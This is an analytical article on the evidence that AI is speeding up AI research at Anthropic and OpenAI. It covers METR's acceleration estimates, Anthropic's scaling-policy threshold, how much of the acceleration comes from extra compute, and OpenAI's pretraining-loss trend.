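METR also read a private version of the August report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

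METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In four months, Anthropic's estimate had gone from "well short of" a doubling to just below one. Either progress had picked up quickly or the April estimate had been too low.

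### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published a much more thorough assessment on November 5. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

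The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) took a trend of about 29 points a year for the later period from METR's chart, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

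The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the noise within one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace had about doubled, and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. This type of index estimates models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties together, so adding other companies' models can change the scores of Anthropic's models. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so the comparison would understate its progress. The first explanation supports an increase of less than half in Anthropic's pace, while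 the second supports a rough doubling.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thought other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

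The pace of progress rose by 90%. If the 80% figure for AI's share of that increase is right, AI alone would have raised the pace by 72%, to about 1.7 times its old level.

Readers can examine the benchmark trend but not the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Because METR also said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, even the full version might not settle the matter.

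The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers. AI improves fastest on these tasks, and researchers can train models on them most directly, so the pace of progress could double on them without doubling on work that is harder to grade.

### A bend, a jump or a late start

A single very large model can make a steady trend look like an acceleration. Mythos Preview was larger than the Opus models before it, and Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models in METR's data rule out that explanation because they kept improving faster than the old trend.

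It is still possible that there was both a jump and a moderate acceleration. dprkay fitted the data with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterward was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the new slope started ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to benefit from the model. dprkay guessed that progress had reached about 2 times the earlier pace by the fall but had been closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

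The choice of curve matters because there are few models to fit. In its own test for acceleration, Epoch AI compares seven shapes, including a straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several smooth curves. With a dozen noisy scores, a sharp break in October 2025 could be hard to tell from a gradual acceleration through 2026, but only the gradual acceleration would match the growth of AI's coding ability.

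In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), posted after METR's assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed that the speedup came from using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason, not from coding agents. nostalgebraist pointed out that the industry's best ECI scores had already begun rising about twice as fast in 2024, when companies started using this method. The 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their scores also began rising about twice as fast.

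Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. If reasoning training caused the first speedup and coding agents caused a second, the frontier should now be advancing about four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup isn't the 2024 speedup with a delay.

This explanation fits the timing well. It is also compatible with part of METR's view, since METR thought non-AI factors mattered in late 2025 and credited AI mainly with keeping the pace up since then. But it doesn't explain why a one-time change in method would still be producing faster progress a year later. OpenAI's earlier speedup also lasted, so perhaps reinforcement learning allows a long series of improvements, each needing its own engineering.

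Hiring is another possible cause of faster progress. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. But companies were already hiring quickly before October 2025, so hiring can explain faster progress only if the research staff began to grow faster or became better.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

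Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the July 2026 version has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the change came from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

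In its stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

The second condition is easy to meet because it requires only plausibility. The first depends on the total pace, and METR's central estimate of 1.9 is too close to 2 to show whether it is met. Cotra's reading is reasonable on that estimate, and with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, it would make little sense to wait for the estimate to reach 2.0. If the true figure is 1.4, Anthropic is well below the threshold.

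Cotra then works out how much more productive the researchers must have become. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace requires software progress to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the labor speedup must be the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

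Diminishing returns raise the required uplift further, because it has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift needed may be about 10 after several months. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

Cotra thinks the two numbers roughly confirm each other. But under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 12 with experiment compute on its previous trend gives an R&D speedup of 3.9 and an overall speedup of nearly 3. METR observed only 1.9. Diminishing returns could explain the difference, as Cotra's argument implies, but so could employees overestimating their own productivity. The estimate of 10 also assumes that AI accounts for the whole change.

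### How much the extra chips contributed

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but said much less about experiment compute. Tadepalli argues that accounting for experiment compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If AI makes researchers more productive, more experiments become worth running, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give researchers more chips. Some of the gain METR credits to AI would then come from the extra chips.

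The argument starts from Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI multiplies research labor by K, and experiment compute rises in response by a factor of C beyond its usual growth. The progress gained from one more chip is then proportional to (K/C)^0.55. If a chip costs as much as before, the company should keep adding chips until another one contributes only as much as it did before the labor increase, which happens when C = K.

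Software progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. If K is 2, labor contributes a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of the joint gain and compute for 45%. METR credited AI with 80% of the acceleration, so AI's labor accounts for 44% of the total, the additional compute for 36%, and everything else for 20%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives these shares.

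Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from how much Anthropic should have increased it, not from a record of what Anthropic did. The result therefore assumes that each chip costs the same no matter how many the researchers want. Tadepalli concedes this is probably false, since Anthropic must either buy more chips or take them from training and customers. The table uses Tadepalli's method in a new calculation for an AI that makes research labor four times as productive.

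| Cost of one more chip after experiment compute doubles | Increase in experiment compute | AI labor's share of the acceleration | Extra compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4× | 44% | 36% |
| 1.15× as high | 2.8× | 50% | 30% |
| 1.5× as high | 2.0× | 57% | 23% |
| 2.5× as high | 1.5× | 64% | 16% |
| 4× as high | 1.3× | 68% | 12% |
| No more chips available | 1× | 80% | 0% |

AI's share stays below half only if the cost rises by less than about 15% with each doubling. That seems too small an increase for a company whose chips all have other profitable uses. With this formula, "somewhat more than half" is a safer reading than "less than half".

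Other considerations support Tadepalli. If labor and compute are complements, researchers who become more productive need more chips to make use of it, so less of the progress can be attributed to AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, which requires compute for all ten. Tadepalli also notes that AI companies seem to spend less on research staff than on R&D compute. If they divide their spending according to what each input contributes, the exponent on labor would be below 0.55.

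Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its chips. For AI to account for 80% of the joint gain, the company would need to have made less than a third of the adjustment that was in its interest. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this, since allocating compute is one of the decisions frontier companies care about most. But new chips take time to arrive, and AI's help grew very quickly during 2026. Anthropic's compute spending was already growing about fourfold a year, and only growth in experiment compute beyond the old trend counts toward an acceleration.

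METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. The extra chips would have been worth much less without AI, so METR could reasonably have attributed their effect to AI, a possibility Tadepalli also raises. But free engineering would not bring extra chips, so an estimate of its effect has to exclude their contribution.

It also changes the estimate of how productive the researchers have become. The next table uses Greenblatt's 2026 formulas to convert several interpretations of METR's data into researcher uplift, and assumes that 80% of each acceleration came from AI and the compute it attracted.

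| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Part due to AI and the compute it attracted | R&D speedup | Uplift, experiment compute on its old path | Uplift, compute growing in step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.63× | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.9× | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 2.9× | 2.5 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 3.3 |

METR's central estimate requires an uplift of 3.8 if compute stayed on its old trend, close to the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in March. If compute grew in step with productivity, the estimate requires an uplift of only 2.1, below Kwa's central estimate of 2.5. With an uplift of 2.1 and compute on its old trend, AI would have progressed only about 1.3 times as fast. These figures exclude Cotra's adjustment for diminishing returns, which would raise all of them.

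### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI released a different kind of evidence in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published how well the company's models predict text after pretraining and before any later training. The usual measure is log-perplexity, also called loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

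*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The fit leaves out one further internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, it improved more in the half year after February 2026 than in the three years before.

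Under standard scaling laws, each doubling of training compute lowers the loss by less than the last, so progress should gradually slow if compute grows steadily. Since progress sped up instead, something besides the usual growth in compute must have changed, and it changed just as OpenAI's researchers were handing most of their engineering to agents.

Whether or not the factor of seven is right, the comparison depends on a very slow period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through reasoning and training done after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

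In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the sudden recovery. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and the company's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of improvements that people had already found, and then used compute that it could have used earlier. GPT-6.2 came five to six months after that model, enough time for another large training run. gw thinks other explanations have to do better than this one and criticizes METR for not including it.

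A backlog would make the break much smaller. Averaged from late 2022 to the summer of 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, less than twice the rate before the break. A backlog doesn't rule out help from AI, since agents may have done much of the work of getting the old ideas into a working training run. But they would then have sped up the use of existing ideas, and the pace would drop once OpenAI had used them up.

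The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and it changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they are, and progress in the slow years would look even slower.

Pretraining loss leaves out much of the improvement in capabilities. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Models learn to write code and solve science problems through reinforcement learning, which does not affect pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the same reason for caution about Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time.

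The indexes that include reinforcement learning have not broken from their trend as OpenAI's loss has. In a December 5 research note, METR suggested as a possible explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For instance, a model could be much better than its predecessors at predicting text but gain less from reasoning at length before it answers. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

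The missing break also matters for nostalgebraist's argument. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents very heavily, so if agents alone could double the pace of AI progress, OpenAI's capability scores should also be showing a second acceleration. The acceleration may take longer to show, because pretraining improvements reach finished products more slowly than improvements in later training.

### Comparing the pace with the growth in code

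Because Anthropic's code output rose in stages, timing can roughly separate the effect of engineering from that of the other changes. Applying the Cobb-Douglas version of Kwa's model and then Greenblatt's formulas gives the overall speedup each stage should have produced if experiment compute had stayed on its previous trend.

| Period | Code per person compared with the old level | Predicted researcher uplift | Predicted overall speedup |
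|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8× | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | more than 45× | 6.7 | 2.2 |

METR's trend line shows Anthropic progressing 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 on. Engineering can't explain such a large speedup that early. Based on the code written in late 2025, the expected speedup is only 1.2 times, and the models released then came from even earlier work. This supports METR's view that something other than AI contributed at first, whether reasoning training, hiring or a larger model.

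dprkay's version, with a pace of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 by the fall, fits the predictions much better. The fit is partly luck, because the last row counts every new line of code as fully valuable, which is very unlikely. If Anthropic's third-quarter uplift was really 3 to 4, the prediction for that quarter would be 1.6 to 1.8. A straight line after October is not proof against engineering either. Under diminishing returns, as in Cotra's argument, a growing uplift may do no more than hold the pace steady.

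The speedup that remains for AI, 1.3 to 1.7 depending on how much the extra chips contributed, must come partly from judgment as well as engineering. By the summer of 2026, Claude was suggesting next steps, interpreting results and, by Anthropic's own index, leading about a quarter of the company's R&D work.

There is an error in the other direction if engineering can still get much cheaper. One Anthropic researcher told METR, in a remark Barlark quotes, that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." Better coding agents would add almost nothing to that person's work. If the same is true of most Anthropic researchers, the October pace already includes most of the speedup possible from cheaper engineering on a fixed supply of chips, apart from improvements that have not yet reached finished models. OpenAI's researchers were evidently still some way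 from that point, since agents there completed only a quarter of the tasks involving inference and serving code without help.
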